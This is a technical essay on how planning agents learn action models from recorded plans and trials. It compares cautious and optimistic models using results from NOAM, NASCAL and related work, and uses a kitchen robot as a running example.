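Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values any variable can take. ε is the share of solvable tasks the agent may be unable to solve, and δ is the probability that the agent misses this target because the recordings happened to be unrepresentative.

The kitchen robot has five actions and four variables, and d is 3 because the robot can be in three places. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 220 × 11.64, or about 2,560 plans. After recording that many plans, there is at least a 95% chance that the robot's model solves at least 95% of solvable tasks. Halving ε doubles the number of plans, while cutting δ to 0.5% adds less than a third.

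A robot with only 24 states would normally need far fewer recordings than the bound requires. It would learn to go from the table to the kitchen with the light on or off from just two recorded trips, one in each condition. The bound is high because it must hold for any source of recordings, including one in which some actions are rare. In this example, the proof ensures that the robot will probably see every action that occurs in at least 0.5% of the plans. The proof also has to allow for 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations of preconditions for the five actions.

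The formula counts grounded actions, so its value grows with the number of objects. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) derived a bound for lifted actions that does not depend on the number of objects. In their example of a truck that can move, load and unload, 324 plans are enough for the same 5% targets. They also tested the learner on 12 domains from planning competitions. It recovered the exact model from a single plan in 11 of them and from two plans in the other.

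When states contain numbers, there may be no such bound. Mordoch and colleagues point out that no safe learner can guarantee good coverage if a precondition may compare two numbers, as in x ≤ y. Suppose every recorded success of an action lies on a circle in the plane of x and y. The safe model allows the action only within the convex hull of these successes, a polygon with its corners on the circle. Any new point on the circle lies outside the polygon, so the model forbids the action there, however many recordings the agent has. A guarantee is possible if each condition limits only one number, as in "the battery is at least 20% charged".

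These guarantees cover only tasks from the same source as the recordings. If the person who made the recordings always worked with the light on, the robot may solve 95% of tasks in a lit hall and none in the dark. Deng and Juba extended the guarantee to actions with chance outcomes, with the same restriction. Similarly, if a planner made the recordings and gave up on the hardest tasks, the guarantee covers only tasks that planner could solve.

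Even with tasks from the right source, a cautious agent that finds no plan should not conclude that none exists. Suppose 90% of all tasks are solvable and the agent solves 95% of those. It then finds no plan for 14.5% of all tasks, made up of the 10% that are impossible and 4.5% that are solvable. Nearly a third of the tasks it gives up on are therefore solvable, and these are the tasks a risky trial could help with.

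### Trials and failures after the first success

Finding an action's first success by trial and error can take a great many attempts, as in the example of the door with ten switches. In *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, Walsh and Littman showed that an agent cannot efficiently learn general action models from raw experience, but can if preconditions are short or a teacher provides solutions on demand. After one success, from a teacher or luck, the remaining work is much easier to predict.

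Suppose n facts held during that success and k of them are real preconditions. The agent can test each fact by trying the action in a state where only that fact is false. It needs n trials, of which k fail and n − k succeed. Each success removes one unnecessary precondition and doubles the number of states in which the pessimistic model allows the action. This count assumes the agent can reach all the states it needs and the facts can change independently.

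An agent can use fewer trials by leaving out several facts at once, but it may then fail more often. The same trade-off occurs in *group testing*, which began during the Second World War as a way to screen blood samples in batches. *Constraining the Number of Positive Responses* (De Bonis, 2016) studies a version in which positive results are harmful, such as checking sealed radioactive sources for leaks, where a contaminated sample exposes the staff to radiation. In action learning, the facts correspond to the sources, the real preconditions to the leaking ones, and a failed trial to a contaminated sample.

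De Bonis proves that if a tester knows only that at most k items are defective, no strategy can guarantee fewer than k positive results. Testing the items one at a time achieves this minimum. An agent that wants as few failures as possible should therefore leave out one fact at a time, but it may need many trials.

To compare strategies, suppose there are eight candidate facts and the agent knows that exactly one is required. It could leave out half of the remaining candidates in each trial, or one at a time. A mixed strategy first leaves out four facts. If that trial fails, the agent tests those four one at a time, and if it succeeds, the agent keeps halving the other four. The averages in the table assume that each fact is equally likely to be the required one.

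| Strategy | Most trials | Most failures | Average trials | Average failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mixed | 4 | 2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| One at a time | 7 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

De Bonis's counting argument shows that no strategy can do better in the worst case. A series of t trials with at most y failures has at most

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, y)

possible sequences of results, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. The agent needs at least eight different sequences to tell the eight candidates apart. With at most one failure there are only t + 1 sequences, so it needs seven trials. With at most two failures, three trials give seven sequences, one too few, and four trials give 11.

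The best strategy depends on how bad a failure is compared with the effort of a trial, including the journey to the right state. Based on the averages, halving is best if a failure is less bad than one trial, the mixed strategy is best if it is between 1 and 2.5 times as bad, and testing one fact at a time is best above that. With more candidates, accepting a second failure can save many trials. With 64 facts and one requirement, an agent may need 63 trials if it can tolerate only one failure, but at most 11 if it can tolerate two.

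In these examples, even a failure can enlarge the pessimistic model, because the agent knows the action has only one precondition. If the action fails with four facts missing, the precondition must be among those four, so the other four are unnecessary. But an agent rarely knows how many preconditions an action has, and without that knowledge a failure does not change the pessimistic model.

Usually, then, a failure is useful only because it prevents later ones. Once the robot has learned that the door needs the key, its optimistic planner stops proposing plans that open the door without it. This doesn't help if the robot would never have tried such a plan, but it can help a lot if a minor failure during practice replaces a serious one during an urgent task.

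### What NOAM gained on new problems

These counts are for a single action. To measure how many whole problems an agent can solve, Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM's two models separately after training, on 100 held-out problems per domain. In the table, recall is the share of applicable test actions that a model allows, and the other columns count problems. "No plan" means that the planner reported that the problem was unsolvable, which never happened with the optimistic model.

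| Domain | Recall (safe / optimistic) | Safe: solved | Safe: no plan | Safe: timed out | Optimistic: solved | Optimistic: timed out | Optimistic: inapplicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0.79 / 0.98 | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Depots | 0.24 / 0.99 | 71 | 2 | 27 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 0.52 / 1.00 | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmland | 0.41 / 0.83 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 5 |
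| Pogo | 0.36 / 0.93 | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Rovers | 0.68 / 0.99 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Sailing | 0.73 / 0.95 | 71 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Satellite | 0.07 / 0.97 | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Sword | 0.22 / 0.96 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 7 |

In Farmland, a further four plans missed the goal because of numerical imprecision.

Over all nine domains, the safe model solved 638 of the 900 problems and the optimistic model solved 721, but the optimistic model produced 111 inapplicable plans. About two thirds of the safe model's unsolved problems were timeouts. In Driverlog, all 47 unsolved problems were timeouts, so the safe model may have allowed plans that the planner didn't find in time. The optimistic model solved those 47 without a failure, perhaps because it made planning faster rather than because it allowed anything the safe model forbade.

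Recall does not reliably predict coverage. In Sword, the safe model allowed only 22% of the applicable actions but solved 96 problems, while in Sailing it allowed 73% and solved 71. An agent needs only one working plan for each problem, so it may not matter that the model forbids most of the alternatives.

Precision can be just as misleading. In Pogo, the optimistic model's precision was 1.00 to two decimal places, yet 76 of its 100 plans were inapplicable. Mordoch and colleagues measured precision on correct plans and random actions, but a planner searches for the easiest route to the goal. An action that the model wrongly allows can create a false shortcut, so even very rare errors can appear in most plans.

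The optimistic model can also be wrong about an action's effects where the safe model is not. In Sword, crafting sticks adds four to the agent's stock. During training the agent never had any sticks when it crafted more, so it learned that the action sets the stock to four. The safe model allows the action only when the stock is zero, where adding four and setting the stock to four give the same result. The optimistic model also allows it when the agent already has sticks, and then predicts the wrong number.

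Mordoch and colleagues describe NOAM as an effective hybrid of the two models, but they do not report how many test problems it would solve by using both. The two models' separate results still set limits on that number. Suppose an agent tries the safe model first, then the optimistic one on every problem still unsolved, with the same planning time for each model as in the test. It solves at least as many problems as the better model alone, and at most the sum of the two models' totals or 100, whichever is smaller. It produces no more inapplicable plans than the optimistic model does alone, and no more than the number of problems the safe model leaves unsolved. The ranges below are calculated from these limits, not measured in an experiment.

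| Domain | Problems solved | Inapplicable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97 to 100 | 0 to 3 |
| Depots | 94 to 100 | 0 or 1 |
| Driverlog | 100 | 0 |
| Farmland | 95 to 100 | 0 to 5 |
| Pogo | 81 to 100 | 0 to 19 |
| Rovers | 88 to 100 | 0 |
| Sailing | 71 to 100 | 0 to 17 |
| Satellite | 71 to 95 | 0 to 2 |
| Sword | 96 to 100 | 0 to 4 |

In total, such an agent would solve between 793 and 895 problems and produce at most 51 inapplicable plans. Even the worst case is better than the optimistic model alone, which solved 721 problems and produced 111 inapplicable plans.

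The number of failed plans for each extra problem solved varies greatly between domains. In Satellite, falling back on the optimistic model solves at least 47 problems beyond the 24 that the safe model solves, and at most two plans fail. In Pogo, the safe model leaves 19 problems unsolved. The optimistic model always produced a plan there, so each of the 19 ends in either a solution or an inapplicable plan, but the results do not show how many end each way. If the optimistic model did as well on these problems as it did overall, the agent would solve about five more and fail on the other 14, or nearly three failures for each problem gained. It might do worse, because the 19 problems may be harder than average.

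These figures leave out the failures during training, but they do show that failures alone are not enough to raise coverage. Under the same limits on successful steps and failed attempts, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, solved 61% of the test problems in Sword and 1% in Pogo. PPO learns which actions to choose but not what each action requires, so it has no model it can use to plan for a new problem.

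### Weighing one trial

An agent that is considering a single risky trial can compare three quantities. Let p be the probability that the trial succeeds, V the value of the later problems that a success would unlock, and C the cost of a failure. If the trial itself costs little, it is worth making when

p × V > (1 − p) × C,

or equivalently when p is greater than C / (V + C).

The agent can put an upper limit on V by comparing its two models. If the optimistic model is complete, learning can never make a problem solvable that this model cannot solve. Exploration can therefore gain at most the problems that the optimistic model solves and the safe model does not. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide when a controller can stop exploring. The controller computes the cost of its task under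 both pessimistic and optimistic assumptions, and the optimistic cost limits how good its performance could ever become. Once the two costs are close enough, the controller stops exploring and concentrates on its main task.

V is harder to estimate for a single trial. If solving a problem requires two untested actions, success with only one of them doesn't make the problem solvable. An agent that judges each trial separately may therefore reject both. It should instead evaluate them together, using their combined cost and the probability that both succeed.

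To estimate p, the agent needs weighted hypotheses like those in OHCAM. The rule also requires a value for C, so it can't be used if nobody can put a limit on the damage.

Suppose the kitchen robot estimates a 40% chance that the door will open in the dark, and expects five of its next 100 tasks to depend on this. If a failed attempt is as bad as losing one task, the expected gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2 tasks and the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the robot should try the door. If a failed attempt jams the lock and the repair is as bad as losing ten tasks, the expected gain is still 2 but the expected loss rises to 6. The robot then needs a 67% chance of success to justify trying, up from 17%, so it should wait for a recording of someone opening the door in the dark.

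## Using the optimistic model to reason without executing its plans

While the robot waits for someone to open the door in the dark, it can search its optimistic model for a plan without carrying the plan out. The search takes only computing time, and its result can show whether the kitchen might be reachable and what the robot should ask about.

### Three possible verdicts

When the pessimistic model is sound and the optimistic model is complete, an agent can sometimes prove that a task has a solution and sometimes prove that it has none, as Aineto and Scala pointed out in 2024. Every task then falls into one of three groups:

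1. *Possible.* The pessimistic model has a plan, and the agent carries it out.
2. *Impossible.* The optimistic model provably has no plan. The agent cannot reach the goal from its current state, so exploring for the sake of this goal is pointless.
3. *Undecided.* The agent has neither proof. It can ask someone, run a simulation, try an experiment or decline the task.

If the robot is in a lit hall with the key in its hand, getting to the kitchen is possible. In a dark hall, the same task is undecided. If the robot is in the kitchen and has to return to the table, but all five of its actions have failed there, then no surviving candidate model allows any action there, so the task is impossible.

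An agent that declines an undecided task should report that it doesn't know whether the task can be done. If it reports that the task is impossible, a person may give up when they might otherwise have turned on the light.

A planner that runs out of time has not shown whether the task can be solved. To prove that a model has no plan, the planner has to rule out every possible plan, for example by checking every state the agent could reach. This is easy with 24 states, but when states contain numbers there may be infinitely many, and no algorithm can determine whether a plan exists for every such task. The agent should therefore treat a task as undecided if the planner times out on both models.

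The second verdict also requires a complete model, not just a permissive one. NOAM's optimistic model, which Mordoch and colleagues designed for exploration, rules out some actions that would work, so a problem with no plan in that model may still be solvable.

### Numeric preconditions with known directions

For states that contain numbers, NASCAL, the system that Aineto and Scala published in 2026, provides both of the bounds that these verdicts need. It assumes that an action's numeric preconditions are linear inequalities of the form

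w · x + b ≥ 0,

where x is the list of numbers in the state. The weights w give the inequality's *orientation*, meaning which quantities it compares and in which direction. The offset b sets the limit. In "the charge is at least 20%", the orientation is "charge, at least" and the offset supplies the 20. NASCAL receives a list of possible orientations for each action and learns only the offsets.

Together, an action's inequalities enclose a *polytope*, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. The pessimistic model starts with an empty polytope and the optimistic model with one that contains every state. NASCAL then adapts VSLAM's update rules to numbers:

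- After a success, it loosens each pessimistic inequality that the state violates, just enough to admit the state. It also deletes any optimistic candidate that would have forbidden the action.
- After a failure, it leaves the pessimistic polytope alone. For each optimistic candidate that would have allowed the attempt, it creates alternatives that each tighten one inequality up to the failed state. It keeps the most permissive alternatives.

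The ramp-climbing robot shows how much the orientations help. It had succeeded with 2 kg at 40% charge, 2 kg at 80% and 10 kg at 80%. Suppose it now knows that the only possible requirements for climbing the ramp are a minimum charge and a maximum load.

| Evidence | Pessimistic model requires | Optimistic model requires |
|---|---|---|
| The three successes | charge at least 40%, load at most 10 kg | nothing |
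| Failure with 12 kg at 20% | no change | charge above 20%, or load below 12 kg |
| Success with 12 kg at 90% | charge at least 40%, load at most 12 kg | charge above 20% |

After the three successes, the pessimistic model allows 8 kg at 60% charge and 2 kg on a full battery, while the convex hull of the same successes allowed neither. The last success shows that 12 kg is not too heavy, so the low charge must have caused the failure.

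### When the effects are still unknown

NASCAL assumes that an action sets each number to a linear function of the numbers before it. Aineto and Scala give an example with a single number x, which an action has changed from 1 to 3. If the effect is x := wx + b, then w + b = 3, which leaves infinitely many possibilities. They can all be written as

x := (3 − λ)x + λ,

where λ can be any rational number. If λ is 0, the action triples x. If λ is 2, it adds 2, and if λ is 3, it sets x to 3. When x is 2, these three versions give 6, 4 and 3. A second success from a different starting value would settle the matter. If the agent knows that the action can only add a constant, the first success is enough, because the constant must be 2.

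The sound model disables the action completely as long as more than one effect is possible. This keeps its plans safe but is stricter than necessary. Under every candidate, the action turns 1 into 3, so the agent could safely repeat it whenever the state is the same as before. Aineto and Scala state that their sound model allows every transition shared by all the consistent models, but this example contradicts that claim.

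In the complete model, λ becomes an extra variable that the planner can set freely, using helper actions that change only λ and its step size. As in VSLAM's complete model, the planner can choose a different effect each time it uses the action. It could triple 2 to get 6 and then add 2 to get 8, although no single candidate allows both steps. Requiring the planner to fix λ before the first action would rule out such plans without losing any that might work.

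The helper actions also make it harder to prove a task impossible. λ can take infinitely many values, so a planner that tries them one at a time never finishes. A proof must cover all of them at once.

### Plan lengths on either side of the optimum

The two models also bound the length of the shortest working plan, which is no longer than the sound model's shortest plan and no shorter than the complete model's. The lower bound holds only if the helper actions don't count towards a plan's length.

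Aineto and Scala measured these limits in six domains. Five of them (Counters, Block-grouping, FO-Counters, Rover and Sailing) came from the International Numeric Planning Competition. The researchers designed the sixth, Shapes, to make preconditions hard to learn. They took the successes from plans and the failures from random walks. Each learner started with one success per action. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They then found the shortest plans for ten test problems with each learned model and with the true one.

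On average, the true optimum lay between the two limits, as the theory requires. In Counters and Block-grouping, both limits reached it almost immediately, because the recorded states lay inside the true preconditions or just outside them, where they are most informative. Convergence was much slower in Sailing and Shapes, because the agent moves through a largely unbounded space and most attempts happen far from the boundaries it needs to learn. A failure 100 metres outside a region gives much less information about where the region ends than a failure one metre outside.

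The researchers also compared NASCAL's sound model with N-SAM, a safe learner that allows an action only within the convex hull of the states where it has succeeded. The two did about equally well in Counters and Block-grouping, but in Sailing and Shapes NASCAL recognized far more of the valid transitions from the same data. N-SAM's plan lengths were further from the optimum in four of the six domains. In Rover and Shapes, its preconditions were so strict that it found no plans.

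This comparison doesn't show that NASCAL is a better learning algorithm, because only NASCAL is given the orientations. Mordoch and colleagues proved that no safe learner with the same information can allow more than N-SAM*, the improved version of N-SAM, so any advantage over N-SAM* must come from extra information. Part of NASCAL's measured lead may also come from using the original N-SAM as the baseline, because it takes longer than N-SAM* to allow an action.

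The extra knowledge can also be wrong. Suppose the ramp actually requires the load in kilograms to be at most an eighth of the charge in per cent. All three of the robot's original successes satisfy this rule. But if NASCAL's list contains only a minimum charge and a maximum load, its supposedly sound model allows the robot to carry 10 kg at 40% charge, when the real limit is 5 kg. N-SAM would not make this mistake, because every point in the triangle between the three successes satisfies the rule.

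Aineto and Scala suggest supplying a larger set of orientations when the true ones are uncertain. Adding the diagonal rule to the list would make the ramp model safe again but would also forbid 8 kg at 60%. If the list included every possible orientation, the pessimistic polytope would shrink to the convex hull, and NASCAL would lose its advantage in learning preconditions. The method is therefore most useful when an engineer knows what kinds of limits apply but not their values, as often happens with fuel, weight or temperature.

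### What exploration could still save

Suppose the robot's shortest pessimistic plan for a task has 14 steps and its shortest optimistic plan has 11. The shortest plan that really works has between 11 and 14 steps, so exploration can save at most three steps each time the robot does the task. An experiment that requires a seven-step detour cannot save more steps than it adds unless the robot will do the task at least three more times. If both plans have the same length, the pessimistic one is already optimal, even if the models still differ on many other states.

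Any plan from the pessimistic model gives a valid upper limit, so the robot doesn't need the shortest one for this calculation. The lower limit can't exceed the length of the shortest optimistic plan. A planner that returns the first optimistic plan it finds may return one with 20 steps when an 11-step plan exists, and using 20 as the lower limit would hide a possible saving. If the planner runs out of time after ruling out every optimistic plan with fewer than nine steps, nine is still a valid lower limit.

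The cap can be far above the real saving, especially when the optimistic plan combines effects that no single candidate allows. It also doesn't measure how likely the saving is. If the pessimistic model has no plan, there is no cap, so the agent has to consider the value of completing the task instead.

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, use a similar gap to choose experiments. In their setting, an invalid action ends the episode, and the agent sorts actions into those certain to be valid, those certain to be invalid and those still uncertain. For each plan that might reach an uncertain action, they calculate

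(best possible total reward − reward collected before the test) / probability of reaching the test.

The best possible reward comes from the most favourable model that fits the evidence. The agent follows the plan with the lowest ratio, unless a plan made up only of certain actions already earns the best possible reward.

One of their examples amounts to a ten-step game that starts in a room with many doors. One unknown door leads to a total reward of 10. Some others lead to a corridor where the agent collects 8 and can then test a door in the last step, earning one more point if it is the right one. The rest end the game with no reward. Once the agent has found the corridor, testing a new door at the start has a ratio of (10 − 0) / 1 = 10, and testing one at the end of the corridor has a ratio of (10 − 8) / 1 = 2. An agent that follows optimistic plans keeps testing doors at the start, because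 an untried door might be worth 10 and the corridor is worth at most 9. An agent that uses the ratio takes the corridor and risks much less.

In simulations with 1,000 random problems, the two agents performed about equally well when they started without information. The ratio helped more when they started with knowledge from a similar earlier task, but this advantage faded as that knowledge became less precise. Reboul and colleagues attribute this to the number of actions certain to be valid, since the agent needs such actions to reach a test with little effort. Their agent also learns more from each attempt than the kitchen robot does, because it sees an exact score for how far the action was from being valid or invalid, not just whether it worked.

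### Asking a teacher for a solution

When a task is undecided, the agent can ask a teacher for a solution. Walsh and Littman studied a teacher who responds with *solution traces*, records of the states and actions in a working plan. They used the same approach to learn descriptions of web services, whose actions can create objects as well as change existing ones.

An agent that can ask a teacher for solutions can need far fewer examples than one that learns from random recordings. Suppose the agent asks only when its pessimistic model has no plan. Any solution it receives must then contain at least one transition that the model forbids. That transition is either the first success of some action or a success without a fact that the model required, so each solution makes the model allow more transitions. The kitchen robot has five actions and describes each state with four facts. Each action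 can have one first success and lose at most four unnecessary preconditions, so the robot needs at most 5 × (1 + 4) = 25 solutions. Stern and Juba's bound for random recordings was about 2,560 plans.

This count depends on the two kinds of proof. If the planner merely timed out on the pessimistic model, the teacher may demonstrate a plan that the model already allowed, and the agent learns nothing. If the task is impossible, the teacher may spend a long time looking for a plan that doesn't exist. With a complete optimistic model, the agent can prove that some tasks are impossible and avoid asking about them.

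The teacher needs to be available when the agent asks and able to solve the task from the agent's current state, but doesn't need to know which facts matter. For example, a person can steer the robot to the door in the dark and have it open the door without knowing whether the light matters. However, the person has to use the robot's own actions, because opening the door by hand doesn't show that the robot's gripper could do it. The robot also has to observe the states along the way, since a list of actions alone would not show which facts were absent.

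### Asking what a plan would do

An agent can ask what would happen if it carried out a particular plan, rather than asking for a solution. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, developed this kind of query to help users find out what an unfamiliar AI system can do. Each query consists of a starting state and a plan. The system runs the plan in a simulator and reports how many steps it completed and what state it reached.

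For example, the query may be to load the same package onto a truck twice. The system reports that it completed one step and that the package is now in the truck. A candidate model in which the package remains at its original location after loading would predict two successful steps, so the answer rules out that model.

Two actions and five facts already allow 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, candidate models. Verma and colleagues therefore consider one detail at a time, such as whether loading requires the truck to be present, requires it to be absent or doesn't depend on it. Their program uses a planner to find a query whose answer depends on which of two options is correct, then eliminates any option that predicts a different answer from the simulator's, along with every full model that contains it. If a query fails because of some other missing precondition, the program finds a state where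 the action works and changes one fact at a time to identify the cause.

The table compares the number of queries with the number of details to settle. The number of details is twice the number of facts times the number of actions, because each fact may matter to an action both as a precondition and as an effect.

| Domain | Facts | Actions | Details to settle | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
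| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

The program learned the correct model in all of these domains and in two simulated environments whose states were given as images. But in one of those environments, Doors, it needed 252 queries to settle only 40 details.

Answering these queries demands much more than answering a request for a solution. The simulator must be able to start in any state a query specifies and must predict failures as accurately as successes. Someone also has to define every fact in terms of the simulator's states. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simulator carry over into the learned model. If the simulated door opens in the dark and the real one doesn't, the robot's pessimistic model is no longer safe. A person could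 answer the queries from memory, but would have to predict the results of many odd plans, such as loading a package twice, and would probably make mistakes.

An agent with two models can ask far fewer questions, because it needs only enough information for its current task. It can take an optimistic plan and ask only about the steps that the pessimistic model doesn't allow. In the dark hall there is one such step, so the robot asks whether the key will open the door when the light is off. If the answer is yes, the pessimistic model now allows a plan. If the answer is no, and the robot already knows its other actions well, the optimistic model no longer allows any plan, and the robot can stop looking for a way in until someone turns on the light.

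## What must be true for a failed action to be harmless

If nobody can answer the robot's question, it can find out by trying the door. Methods that learn from such failures rely on the assumptions that a failed action changes nothing, that the agent notices the failure at once, that it can return to earlier states, and that it can make many attempts. A simulator can meet all these conditions, but a robot in a real kitchen often can't.

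### A failed action changes nothing

Mordoch and colleagues assume for simplicity that an action with an unmet precondition leaves the state unchanged. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011) made the same assumption before NOAM, in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, which studied planners that know which preconditions and effects an action might have, but not which it actually has. They made it so that a plan could include a backup action in case an earlier one fails.

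In the paper's example, the first action may have an unmet precondition, and the second may achieve the goal if the first does not. Eight candidate models are equally likely. The plan works in six of them, or 75%, if a failed first action is harmless, but in only four if the failure ruins the plan. If the unmet precondition is instead 90% likely to be real, the chance of success is 55% when failure is harmless and 10% when it ruins the plan.

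*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) also uses this rule, which planning researchers call generous execution. The paper defines a dead state as well, from which the agent can never reach the goal. A planner could instead treat every failed action as leading there, but that would be as unrealistic as assuming that failures never matter.

Some physical failures fit the assumption. A gripper that closes on nothing leaves the kitchen as it was. *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (Jazzaa, McCluskey and Peebles, 2025) describes a robot whose tool slips on a greasy bolt, and the bolt stays in place. But a gripper can also knock over a glass. In one example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), a collection of robot failures, a bottle tips and rolls away after the robot releases it. In another, a robot adds a third bowl to a stack, knocks the stack apart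 and fails to rebuild it.

Such failures can corrupt a learned model. The OLAM algorithm of Lamanna and colleagues observes the new state after a successful action, but after a failure it keeps the state it had already recorded. Suppose the kitchen robot tries to lift a standing glass and knocks it over. OLAM's record still has the glass upright. The robot then rolls the glass across the table, which works only because the glass is lying on its side. Because the record has a standing glass rolling, OLAM deletes from its cautious model the real precondition that a glass must be on its side to roll.

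Observing the state after every attempt would prevent this mistake. The preconditions would then stay safe, because they depend only on the states in which actions succeeded. But the agent still couldn't predict what a failed attempt would change, so it couldn't count on resuming its safe plan.

### The agent notices every failure

Software usually returns an error when it rejects a command, but a robot has to work out from its sensors whether an action succeeded. In *Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility*, Noseworthy, Moses and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm learn which towers of unevenly weighted blocks would stand. Each block had a printed marker on every face, and after each placement a camera on the arm's wrist checked whether the block was in the right place. They point out that a robot with a different job, such as packing a container, would need a new way to detect failures.

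*Guardian* (2025) describes a more general detector, a model trained on images and text to recognize when a robot has failed. The real-robot data consisted of successful demonstrations, so the developers had to construct failures from them. One method replaces the picture taken after an action with the one taken before it, to show no progress. The result matches the harmless failure that planning researchers assume. A detector trained only on such pictures might miss a failure in which a glass has moved and broken.

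A missed failure is worse for the pessimistic model than a false alarm. The model learns only from successes, so a false alarm leaves it unchanged. But if the agent mistakes a failure for a success, it deletes every precondition that did not hold at the time. For example, if a robot puts a bottle on a sloping shelf and records a success just before the bottle rolls off, it deletes "the shelf is level" from the preconditions. The learner never restores a deleted precondition, so its supposedly safe model will keep allowing bottles on sloping shelves. Waiting a few seconds before checking would catch this failure, but would miss slower ones, such as a slow leak.

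### The agent can return to earlier states

In the mistake-bounded framework of Mehta and colleagues, a problem generator puts the simulator into a new starting state for each task. Their planned exploration has no generator, so they assume that the states form separate *strongly connected* regions. The agent can get from any state in a region to any other state in it, and no action leads out of the region, so the agent has to learn only about the region where it starts.

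The kitchen robot's environment violates this assumption, because the robot can enter the kitchen but cannot leave. Entering is a successful action, so an optimistic agent can trap itself even if every failed action is harmless.

Standard benchmarks rarely expose this danger. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) calls a planning problem invertible if the agent can undo every action, and proves that if such a problem is solvable, the goal can be reached from every state. Most of the benchmark problems it considers are invertible, so an exploration method can do well on them without being able to avoid traps.

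A physical robot also needs a way to reset its surroundings. Noseworthy and colleagues' arm cleared away fallen blocks by itself, but people had to help when a block fell off the table or when blocks lay too close together for the arm to grasp, so a fallen tower was reversible partly because people were present.

### Another attempt costs little

NOAM can make up to 50,000 failed attempts in a single exploration phase. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), a real robot took 700 hours to make about 50,000 attempts to grasp objects. At that rate, one of NOAM's exploration phases could last 29 days. If all 80 training episodes reached the limit, training would take more than six years.

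Noseworthy and colleagues' robot arm took 55 hours to build 400 towers, about eight minutes per tower, so it had to choose its trials well. Like OLAM, it tested one uncertain step at a time, trying a tower only if it had already seen everything below the top block stand. From these towers, it chose the ones for which the predictions of ten neural networks differed most.

Noseworthy and colleagues report how many towers failed after training, but not how many fell during it. The robot used new blocks to build ten five-block towers for each of three goals, with three different models predicting which towers would stand. The table shows the number of failures.

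| Model | Tallest tower | Longest overhang | Largest unsupported area | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, with perfect placement | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Simulated, with placement errors | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Learned on the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The calculated model had the physics right but did not account for small errors in placement. When the planner looked for the longest overhang, it chose towers that would barely stand, and most of them fell. Rare errors in NOAM's optimistic model spoiled most of its plans in Pogo for a similar reason. The learned model had three fewer failures than the simulated one, a difference that could be due to chance.

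How an agent searches for a limit also affects how often it fails. Jazzaa and colleagues had a humanoid robot correct its own planning model. After a failure, their program finds a value that no earlier success had and moves it one step towards the nearest successful value. If an action failed at 24 and the nearest success was at 20, the robot next tries 23. If the real limit is 20, it will fail three more times, at 23, 22 and 21. Working upwards from 20 would cause only one more failure, at 21.

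A robot can also practise in simulation. After a real failure, *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates 20 simulated scenes based on it and uses the results to improve the robot's predictions. The robot still has to fail once, but it doesn't have to repeat the failure on real hardware.

### Errors that no failure reveals

An agent can also learn the wrong effect of an action that works every time. In the Sword domain, NOAM learned that crafting sticks sets the stock to four instead of adding four. None of the attempts it learned this from failed, so the agent had no sign of the error. It made similar errors about two other actions. The optimistic model's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true numbers, was 3.77 in Sword and zero in every other domain.

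The safe model included the precondition that the stock must be zero. This precondition was unnecessary, but it kept the model from making wrong predictions. Deleting it to tidy up the model would make the model unsafe.

The same mistake could be dangerous in a physical system. Suppose a pump adds 4 ml each time it runs, but the tank was empty in every trial, so the agent learns that pumping sets the level to 4 ml. When the tank already holds 3 ml, the pump runs normally and the level rises to 7 ml. The agent can discover the error if it compares each result with its prediction, as Mehta and colleagues' learner does, but not if it checks only whether the pump ran. Even with that comparison, it may discover the error only after the tank has overflowed.

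### Refused actions and actions that go wrong

Whether a failure is harmless depends largely on whether anything checks the precondition before the action starts. An online shop rejects an order for an item that is out of stock, and an interlock keeps a microwave oven from starting with the door open, so neither action takes place. But if nothing checks the weight of a pan before a robot lifts it, the arm moves anyway, and a pan that is too heavy may fall. The action has then taken place with a different result from the one the agent wanted.

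When software or an interlock enforces a precondition, a failed attempt usually changes nothing, and the agent learns of the failure at once and can try again with little effort. But a keypad that locks after three wrong codes, for example, changes its internal state with each wrong code, even if the door looks the same.

Engineers can add such checks, for example a scale that stops the arm from lifting heavy pans. But they must know the precondition first, and an agent explores because nobody has written the preconditions down. A general limit on force or speed is more useful because it can reduce the damage whatever the cause. It might have protected the robot arm in Jewett and colleagues' experiments, where a hidden magnetic block could put too much force on the joints. However, an arm that stops halfway may still have changed the state.

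### Checking in advance whether an action can be undone

In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) studied when an agent can undo an action by taking other actions that restore the original state. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) explain in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* that a reversible action cannot lead to a dead end, because the agent can always go back and do something else. Checking reversibility is in general at least as hard as planning. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some related problems are undecidable for lifted actions, meaning that no program can solve every case.

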